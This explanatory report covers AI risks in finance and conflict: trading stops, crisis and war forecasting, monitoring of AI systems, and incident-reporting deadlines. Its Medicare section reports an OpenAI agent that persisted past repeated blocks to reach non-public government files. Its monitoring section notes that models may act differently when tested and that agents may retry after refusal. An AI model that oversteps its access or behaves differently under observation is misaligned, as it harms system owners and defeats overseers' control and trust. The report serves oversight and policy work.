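In April, the Bank of England rejected an accusation by Members of Parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and cited its scenario tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. It wanted checks on whether system-level safeguards are adequate as agents gain autonomy, but its record does not mention a market-wide stop.

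Someone would have to decide when to use such a stop. An exchange could act fastest, but it sees only its own market and loses income when trading stops. A regulator or central bank has a wider view, but its officials would have to judge within minutes whether faulty AI was responsible. Investigators needed almost five months to publish their account of the 2010 flash crash, and experts still disagree about what caused it. An automatic trigger based on prices would avoid this judgement, but it would also stop trading when prices were falling for good reasons.

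The stop would also need a way to recognise AI orders. EU rules already require firms to label orders generated by an algorithm and to record which algorithm was used. But the label covers simple programs as well as advanced agents, and each firm chooses its own codes. If 50 firms used the same language model, it could appear under 50 different codes. A register could link each code to the underlying model and its version. Even then, if a human trader typed in an order that a chatbot had recommended, the record might show only the trader. Firms would also have a reason to avoid the label if it could prevent them from selling in a crisis.

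Stopping orders from AI agents could make a fall in prices worse, because some of the agents may be buying. The invented figures below show the orders waiting at one moment, in millions of pounds.

| | AI sales | AI purchases | Other sales | Other purchases | Excess sales before the stop | Excess sales after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents mostly panic | 600 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 200 | None |
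| Agents mostly make markets | 400 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

In the second case, the stop doubles the excess of sales. It would also interrupt hedging. A bank that had sold its clients insurance against falling shares might need to sell futures as prices dropped. If its agent couldn't sell them, the bank could suffer large losses, or it could hedge in another market and spread the selling there.

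A narrower stop might do less harm. It could exempt purchases and approved hedges, or slow large sales. It could also apply only to one faulty version of a model, though firms using that version would then be unable to sell while their competitors sold. Halting everyone would be fairer and wouldn't require labels, but US stock markets already have such a halt, triggered when prices fall 7%. A new stop would add most in markets without one, or if it could respond to clear evidence of a malfunction before prices had fallen that far.

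### Are the existing rules enough?

Technology-neutral rules apply to an action regardless of the tool used. The FSB's June text notes that international standard-setters favour this approach. One good reason for it is that a $1 billion sale has much the same effect on prices whether an AI agent, a simple program or a person orders it. A special rule for AI would also need a definition that might soon be out of date, and firms could redesign their software to fall outside it. Knight's and Citigroup's mistakes happened under rules that already required controls, so better enforcement might have helped more than another rule.

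Breeden's doubts are still reasonable. As she pointed out, the existing frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Testing a program before launch is informative if the program stays the same, but a supplier can update a language model even if the trading firm doesn't change its own code. The Financial Policy Committee adds that agents can destabilise a market together even when each does what its owner intended. Checking each firm separately would not reveal this.

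A reasonable compromise would keep the same order limits, haircuts and capital rules for everyone, and add a few duties for firms that use AI agents. These firms could record which model was behind each order and repeat their tests whenever the supplier changed the model. For agents that act for consumers, the committee already wants records of which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. These duties would cost much less than a market-wide stop, and without the records a regulator could not limit a stop to a faulty model.

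## How well can wars and financial crises be predicted?

Some safeguards, such as higher capital requirements or talks between rival armed forces, take months to arrange, so they work best if somebody sees the danger early. Forecasters can identify countries and periods in which a financial crisis or a war is several times more likely than usual. They are much worse at predicting when one will begin, and worst at predicting a war in a place that has been peaceful. Because both events are rare, even good indicators mostly give false alarms.

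### The chance that an alarm is right

An indicator's sensitivity is the share of crises it catches. Its specificity is the share of calm years in which it correctly gives no alarm. But a minister who has just received an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That also depends on the base rate *b*, which is how often crises happen in general:

chance that an alarm is right = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

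The table applies this to two invented indicators over 10,000 years, one for financial crises and one for a rarer event, such as a war between two particular rivals.

| | Financial crisis | Rarer event |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate per year | 4% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Calm years wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Correct alarms | 320 of 400 events | 45 of 50 events |
| False alarms | 1,920 | About 498 |
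| Chance that an alarm is right | 14% | 8% |
| Chance of an event without an alarm | 1% | 0.05% |

The indicator for the rarer event is better in both respects, but a smaller share of its alarms are right because the event is so rare. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one calm year in 220.

These alarms are still informative. The financial alarm raises the estimated risk of a crisis from 4% to 14%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because crises are rare. The financial indicator is right in 80% of years, but predicting "no crisis" every year would be right in 96% of them and would never give a warning.

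### Debt and asset prices before a financial crisis

When banks lend freely, people can pay more for houses and shares, and the higher prices make further loans look safe. If prices then fall, many borrowers owe more than their assets are worth. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this pattern gives a usable warning. It used data on debt and prices in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, and took crisis dates from Baron, Verner and Xiong's work on bank shares.

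Fast growth in debt was a weak indicator by itself. Even an unusually large increase of two standard deviations raised the chance of a crisis within three years by only about 11 percentage points. Crises were much more likely when debt and prices had boomed together. Greenwood and colleagues put a country in the business "red zone" if, over the previous three years, business debt had grown by more than about 9% of national output and share prices had risen by more than about 30% after inflation. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices, with thresholds of about 8% and 14%. A "yellow zone" covers milder booms.

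| Signal | Country-years with the signal | Crisis began within three years | Crises caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

In normal times, when neither debt nor prices had grown quickly, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before its crisis began in 2007.

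The indicator is much less useful for predicting when a crisis will start. Of the 294 years that fell within three years after either red zone, only 32 (11%) were the first year of a crisis. The long delay before a crisis gives regulators time to make banks raise capital, but is little help to investors deciding when to sell. It also helps explain why Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, three senior US officials who managed the 2008 crisis, called such crises unpredictable.

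The figures probably overstate the amount of evidence. Booms last several years, so the 75 country-years in the business red zone include the same booms more than once. Many countries also had their crises together in 2007 and 2008. However, the results were similar when the researchers used only data from before 2008, and when they set the thresholds using only data available at the time.

Financial crises can also spread from other countries. Germany was nowhere near either red zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues took those countries into account, they estimated a 37% chance of a German crisis within three years, and one began in 2008. Their data already included 2008, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

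The indicator might not detect a crisis that began with AI companies. New debt for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026 equaled roughly 2% of US output, well below the red-zone threshold for business debt. The threshold applies to all business debt, so if other companies' debt were growing slowly, the country could stay out of the red zone while one industry borrowed heavily.

### Machine learning on unseen data

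A flexible machine-learning model can fit almost any history by memorising accidental details of the data, so a good fit is little evidence that it can predict. Researchers therefore usually train the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on another, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains.

*Depth-Efficient Quantum Topological Data Analysis for Regime-Specific Detection of Financial Stress* (2026) illustrates how hard this test is. Its indicator, β<sub>1</sub>, counts loops in the shape of a dataset. On 64 unseen periods, it flagged all ten periods of financial stress, but only 28% of its alarms were right. This means it also flagged about 26 of the 54 calm periods.

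Researchers often summarise such results with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen stressful period gets a higher score than a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The indicator's AUC was 0.818, compared with 0.652 for a simple measure based on how much prices fluctuate. But for the COVID-19 shock of 2020, its AUC was 0.009, meaning it almost always scored calm periods as more dangerous than stressful ones. One study with ten positive cases is too little evidence to judge machine learning in general, but the failure in 2020 shows that an indicator that recognises one kind of crisis can do worse than guessing on another.

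### How VIEWS forecasts deaths in conflicts

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). It forecasts how many people will die each month in conflicts that involve a government, using death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). The forecasts cover whole countries and map squares about 55 km wide at the equator. The models use data on past violence, population, geography, natural resources and climate, along with some economic data.

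*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Thirteen teams had to give a probability for each possible number of deaths, because an average can hide a small chance of a massacre. An average of 1.2 deaths, for example, could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120. The teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only earlier data, and then forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future.

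One of the entries, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025), splits the task in two. One part of the model estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given square and month. The other, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many. To forecast December 2018 from data that ended in October 2017, the model learned how conditions in earlier months were related to deaths 14 months later.

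The main score compares the forecast probabilities with what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. It scores about 1 if nobody dies and about 82 if 101 people die. A more cautious forecast that gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120 deaths scores 30 in both cases.

### Do the models beat simple rules?

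A complicated model is worth having only if it predicts better than rules anyone could apply. Hegre and colleagues scored several such rules on their predictions for countries.

| Rule | Average, 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| Deaths will stay close to the last known month | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Each of the country's last 12 months is equally likely to repeat | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
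| Any month from any country in the last 20 years may repeat | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

On average, forecasts that repeated a country's last 12 months were only 13% better than an unrealistic forecast of world peace. Forecasts that repeated the last known month did very badly for 2023, because they extended the extreme death toll of October 2022 through the whole year.

In the part of the competition that tested forecasts of events that had not yet happened, the 12-month rule led the interim rankings for both countries and map squares as of February 2025, according to PRIO. Two statistical models were close behind for countries. The rankings were not final, because the test year had several months left to run.

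The March 2026 version of the study by Mittermaier and colleagues is more favourable to the models. Their models beat the simple rules on nearly every measure, though only by very small margins. Almost every square has no deaths in a typical month, so all forecasts score well on those squares and their average scores are close. The researchers ran a simulation and found that such small differences probably reflect sizeable improvements where there is violence. When they compared only countries and years with some violence, their models clearly did better. The simple rules did better in peaceful countries, where predicting no deaths is nearly always right.

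Forecasts can also exaggerate how far violence will spread. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, while a rival model called ShapeFinder predicted this for eight squares. It happened in seven. This is a single example from a study that promotes ShapeFinder, and the totals don't show whether either model predicted the right squares.

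### Why new wars are harder to predict

Past violence is the best available predictor of future violence. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports conflict deaths by country from August 2024 to July 2025. Ukraine had the most, with 57,166, followed by Israel and the Palestinian territories, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Russia and Mexico. All of them were already at war or suffering serious violence before August 2024, so a list of the previous year's worst conflicts would have been a fairly good forecast.

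A new war has no such history. The other information in the models, such as poverty or geography, changes slowly, so it can help show where a war is more likely but is little help in predicting the month it will start. Mittermaier and colleagues also point out that the data may not capture decision-makers' motives. There are few outbreaks to learn from, since 87% of country-months in the VIEWS data have no conflict deaths.

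In an earlier VIEWS competition, most models scored worse on common measures than a rule that predicted no change, and even sophisticated models did poorly at predicting outbreaks of violence in peaceful places. Forecasts for 2022 had the same weakness. They used data up to October 2021, four months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a forecast that repeated the figures from the previous 12 months scored slightly worse than one that predicted no deaths anywhere.

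Governments can sometimes predict a war better when they have direct evidence of preparations. US officials warned publicly of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine for weeks beforehand because they could see Russian troops gathering and had intelligence about Russian plans. Many European governments doubted the warning, and it did not prevent the war.

### Why these tools may miss a harm caused by AI

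Forecasting models need past cases to learn from, and there is no clear case of AI causing a war or a financial crisis. The lack of such cases doesn't prove that AI is safe, just as a series of military incidents that didn't lead to war doesn't prove that such incidents are safe.

The data used in these forecasts arrive too slowly to warn of some dangers. Greenwood and colleagues used yearly figures, and the VIEWS competition left a gap of more than two months between the last data and the first forecast, but the flash crash of 2010 was largely over in less than half an hour. Measurements of the AI systems themselves might give a faster warning.

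Slow indicators are still useful for finding weaknesses that would make an AI error more damaging. When debt is high, more investors would probably have to sell if a trading agent malfunctioned, although debt levels don't show when that will happen. A conflict forecast can identify a border where a false report would be especially dangerous.

A warning can also change the outcome. Suppose regulators receive 100 warnings, and a crisis would follow 36 of them if nobody acted. If the regulators prevent half of these crises, only 18 warnings appear to have been right, which can make the indicator seem less reliable than it is.

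A warning can also help cause the crisis it predicts if it frightens people. In 1932, the US government began to publish the names of banks that had borrowed from its rescue agency, and some depositors took a listing as a sign that the bank was weak. A published estimate that a bank had a 10% chance of failing could start a run that ruined it. If thousands of trading agents followed the same public indicator, a warning from it could make them all sell at once. Regulators could keep such warnings confidential, but then outsiders could not check how often the warnings were right.

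Conflict forecasts raise a similar problem. VIEWS publishes all of its forecasts, and the British, German and Canadian governments use them, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026). For political reasons, these governments rarely explain how they use them. Without that information, when a predicted war does not happen, researchers cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong or helped prevent the war.

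### How certain must a warning be?

The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that the action would have averted. If the chance of a crisis is *p*, acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

*M* is only the harm that an action would prevent, which is rarely all the harm from a war or crisis. The invented figures below show how much the threshold varies.

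| Action | Loss averted in a real crisis, per $1 wasted on a false alarm | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|
| Phone the rival navy, or ask banks to test their access to central bank loans | $999 | 0.1% |
| Postpone an exercise near the border, or raise capital requirements | $19 | 5% |
| Mobilise the army, or freeze bank withdrawals | $1 | 50% |

The two alarms in the earlier calculation were right 14% and 8% of the time, which would be enough to justify the actions in the first two rows but not those in the last. Mobilising might need an even higher threshold, because it could provoke the war it was meant to prepare for.

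The same reasoning can help a regulator choose how sensitive an indicator should be. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, a regulator who acted whenever either red zone had appeared in the previous three years would have acted before 32 of the 50 crises, but also needlessly in 262 calm years, about eight for each crisis caught. Using the yellow zone would have caught nine more crises but added 463 needless years, about 51 for each extra crisis. The red zone is therefore the better trigger if missing a crisis does between 8 and 51 times as much harm as a needless year of action.

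Greenwood and colleagues give an example in this range. They put the lasting cost of a financial crisis at about one and a half years' output. If early action would reduce this by 30%, a miss costs 45% of a year's output. If needless action lowers output by 1% for two years, a false alarm costs 2%, so a miss costs 22.5 times as much. They conclude that a regulator facing these costs should act once a country enters either red zone, and that milder steps could begin in the yellow zone.

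Greenwood and colleagues say there is a lack of rigorous estimates of the economic cost of acting on crisis warnings, which is the weak point in the case for doing so. They found that output grew fairly normally after false alarms, and suggest that false alarms may therefore do little economic damage. But this mainly shows what happens when a boom ends without a crisis, not how much output a country would lose if its regulator restricted lending in response to a false alarm.

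Aid agencies are trying to build such triggers into their procedures. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on a fund that would use conflict forecasts to release money before a food crisis develops. If the region stayed peaceful, the food would still feed people, so a false alarm would waste less than most. Many military precautions have no such benefit after a false alarm, but a phone call between two navies takes little time and confirms that the line works. Making one after each of the 498 false alarms in the first table would take officers a few hours in total.

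## What should be monitored in the AI systems themselves?

Forecasts based on debt or past violence can show where an AI error would do the most damage, but not whether a system has started making errors. Measuring the systems themselves in four ways could give an earlier warning, but in most cases the people who need the data don't have them.

| Sign | What to measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
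| Exposure | What an agent may do without approval, and how much it could do before anyone stopped it | Each firm or armed force, for its own systems |
| Concentration | The share of decisions that depends on each supplier | Suppliers know their customers, but each customer knows only its own suppliers |
| Similarity | How alike different firms' agents act in the same situation | Nobody, until someone runs a test |
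| Behaviour | Whether a system's advice changes after an update | The user, if it has kept the old answers |

### Exposure

A firm can estimate its exposure by multiplying the value an agent may trade per minute by the number of minutes staff would need to stop it. Suppose a bank's agent may place 50 orders a minute without approval, each worth up to $2 million. It could trade $100 million a minute, so if staff need ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, the exposure is $1 billion. Halving the response time reduces the exposure as much as halving the order limit, and the bank can measure its response time in a drill.

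A military headquarters could count how many recommendations each officer approves per hour and how many minutes pass between a recommendation and the action. The operator of an agent that works on computer networks should mainly monitor which systems the agent can reach without permission, and should also count how often it tries another way in after being refused.

### Concentration

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 if a single provider has the whole market and close to 0 if there are many small ones. For four providers with equal shares, it is

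0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.25<sup>2</sup> + 0.25<sup>2</sup> = 0.25

If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is

0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.52

Both markets have four providers, but the second is about as concentrated as a market with two equal providers. The index is also the chance that two random decisions depend on the same provider. If all the systems from one provider make the same errors, and different providers' errors are independent, the typical size of the combined error is proportional to the square root of the index. Compared with a single provider, the combined error is typically 50% as large with four equal providers and 72% as large with the unequal shares.

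The index depends on what the shares measure. Counting firms would give a small broker the same weight as a bank that trades a thousand times as much, so a regulator worried about forced selling should weight firms by the value they trade. The index can also be low for models but much higher for the computers they run on. If three of the four equal providers rent from one cloud company and the fourth rents from another, the index is 0.25 for models but 0.63 for cloud companies.

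### Similarity

Concentration among model providers is only a rough guide to correlated behaviour, because models from different companies can react alike and copies of one model can react differently. A regulator could test for similarity directly by sending the same stress scenario to many firms. Each firm would run its own agent, with its real instructions, on a system disconnected from the market, and return only the orders the agent tried to place.

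A simple score is the gap between purchases and sales, divided by their sum. Suppose five agents read that a large bank is in trouble. Four sell $80 million of shares in total, and the fifth buys $20 million. The score is 60 / 100, or 0.6. If the fifth had sold too, it would be 1. But a small group will often lean one way by chance. If five agents placed orders of the same size and each chose at random whether to buy or sell, they would score 0.375 on average, while 100 such agents would score about 0.08. The regulator should therefore use many agents and many scenarios, and compare the result with the score expected by chance.

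A high score can be appropriate, because agents should sell if the news is true and the shares are overpriced. In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, similar traders kept prices accurate until they all read the same false comments. The test therefore needs pairs of scenarios, one with a true report and the other with a false one that the agents could have checked. If most agents sell in both, the firms share a weakness that a forger could exploit.

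### Behaviour after an update

An organisation that uses a language model for crisis advice should keep a fixed set of scenarios and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model. It should use its real instructions and settings, because small changes to either altered the results of wargame tests. It also has to run each scenario many times to tell a real change from chance. If the old version recommended force in 20 of 200 answers and the new one in 36 of 200, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. With the same rates in only 50 answers per version (5 and 9), it would arise by chance about one time in four.

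The user may not know when the developer has changed the model, so the contract should oblige the supplier to announce each update. It should also oblige the supplier to keep the old version available until the user has finished testing the new one, because only the user knows which questions its staff ask.

A model may also recognise when it is being tested. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, cited evidence that some models behave differently in testing and in real life. The user could compare the model's test answers with its advice in daily work, for instance by tracking how often it recommends force in each.

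### What financial authorities collect now

Financial authorities mostly measure how many firms use AI and for what. In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that most respondents collect data on adoption, usually through surveys. Fewer than half do so every year and none do so more often, although a supplier can release several versions of a model within a year.

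Most of the reporting is voluntary, so firms with something to hide may not answer. Definitions also vary. When banks modify a model they bought, some will report it as the supplier's and others as their own, which makes any measure of concentration less reliable.

One of the most detailed surveys, run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), shows a rapid move towards outside suppliers.

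| UK financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses that a third party implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model providers' share of all providers named | 18% | 44% |

Firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly material in 2024, which means that much of this dependence was for minor tasks. The published figures are also not detailed enough to calculate the Herfindahl index exactly. If the top three providers together hold 44% of the market, the index could be from about 0.06 to 0.19, depending on how they and the smaller providers divide their shares.

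The largest gap in monitoring is the similarity between AI systems. The Financial Stability Board states that direct measures, such as stress-test results or a measure of how AI models interact, are not available. It suggests substitutes, including the number of firms that use each popular model. It also cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. Outages usually have nothing to do with the day's financial news, so if trading changes when a model stops working, some traders were probably relying on it. Researchers can find this out without any firm's confidential data.

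EU rules require labels on algorithmic orders, and these provide faster data. After a sudden market fall, a regulator can use them to calculate how much of the selling came from algorithms, but not which language models were involved.

The Bank of England's joint work on herding with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) may help fill the gap. The BIS's *Project Logos*, announced in June 2026, is building a simulated market in which language models and rule-based programs manage portfolios under the same conditions. The agents will be the researchers' own, so the project can show which designs are risky but not how many firms use them.

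### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Laws on AI incidents set deadlines for reporting them to the authorities. The EU AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems will take effect when its other duties for those systems do. A voluntary code adds details for the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
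| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Serious breach of the model's cybersecurity | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU lets a company send an incomplete first report and add the details later, so uncertainty does not excuse missing the deadline. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

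All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company that doesn't look for incidents can therefore report very late without breaking the law.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The agent kept going despite repeated blocks, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

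The dates below come mainly from the press conference and from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The August date is from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
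| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, alerts Australia's cyber intelligence service and takes the portal offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 98 |

(It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so on Australian time each interval from 10 September onwards is a day shorter.)

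OpenAI attributed the 30 days between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a weak reason for silence, because OpenAI could have said in its first message that the facts were uncertain. It sent the email to a Services Australia mailbox for tips from the public, so staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. Once they had seen it, they needed only about four days to confirm the weakness.

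Nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days, and OpenAI found it only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay after discovery. The government would have known by day 69 under a 15-day deadline and by day 55 under a 24-hour one. Automatic alerts when an agent continues after repeated refusals would probably have saved more time than a stricter law. The Australian government also missed the breach, and its investigation was to examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

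The laws in the table also probably would not have required a report, because nobody died and the breach did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

Services Australia rated the impact of the breach as "low". That was reasonable for the data involved, but a rating based only on damage does not reflect what the breach revealed about the agent. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until day 93. A second rating, for the harm the same behaviour could cause on a more sensitive system, might have brought the report to the institute sooner.

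On 10 November, Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported. The government had not yet made clear how long companies would have to report incidents. *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament they supported mandatory reporting.

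### How aviation learns from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and warns the industry. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

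A reporting system for AI could collect cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions or a person caught a dangerous false claim just in time. The body that receives the reports should be separate from the one that imposes fines, because companies otherwise have a reason to report as little as possible. Australia may encourage reporting by giving companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

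The comparison is limited because a pilot usually knows that something went wrong, whereas OpenAI did not know for 54 days. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may mean more incidents or just more honesty. A reporting system for AI would therefore need both voluntary reports from people and mandatory records from the agents.

### Military near misses and unexplained intrusions

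No public system collects reports of near misses involving military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, and the American laws exclude lawful federal activity. The public learned of the false report about a Chinese ship only because people spoke to CNN months later. With such a system, other armed forces that use chatbots for intelligence could have learned from the error earlier. Without one, nobody outside the military can tell how many similar cases there have been.

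A detailed report of an AI error could show an enemy how to deceive a military system, but armed forces can publish the number of near misses and their general causes without revealing much. In October 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a report on the false missile alarms of the previous year and a half. Armed forces could share the details of AI errors with a legislative committee that has security clearance, and with allies that use the same software.

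A government that detects an intrusion by an AI agent may not know that the agent acted without orders. When a reporter asked Albanese whether a state was behind the Medicare breach, OpenAI had already acknowledged that the agent was its own. If a rival of the United States had found a similar intrusion in its defence ministry in June, it would have been 54 days before anyone could explain it. US officials could have honestly denied any knowledge of the attack over a hotline, but the denial would have looked like a lie.

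AI developers could reduce this danger by keeping records of their agents' outside connections that are searchable within hours. A government that received a complaint could then ask each developer whether one of its agents was responsible. This would require cooperation because, as the British think tank Chatham House points out, private companies hold most of the information about AI failures. Chatham House recommends developing ways to trace who is responsible for incidents before a crisis happens, and having third parties monitor for signs of unusual behaviour that are visible from outside when authorities can't see into private systems. Neither measure would identify an agent whose owner kept no records or refused to share them.

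### Who should be told, and when?

If a company publishes a weakness before the owner has repaired it, criminals may use it. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish alone. The portal was already offline by then, but a short delay was still sensible because the agency had not finished repairing its code. The government's decision to withhold the findings of the later review is harder to justify, because other countries could have learned from them why the breach went unnoticed.

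Trading firms also have good reason to keep their strategies secret, but a regulator can measure similarity from their orders without seeing the instructions behind them. It could publish the overall score but keep the scenarios confidential, so that a forger doesn't learn which false headline makes the most agents sell. California handles incident reports in a similar way. It exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

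Public warnings, especially about a bank, can also cause alarm, and most early reports will turn out to describe harmless events because serious incidents are rare. The first message should therefore go to whoever can take a precaution that does little harm if the report is wrong, such as taking a statistics website offline for a few days. For a suspected intrusion, that is the owner of the affected system, who should be told on the day of discovery through a contact who will read the message. The regulator could be told within days and the public after the repair, unless people need to protect themselves sooner, for example because an agent has exposed their bank details.
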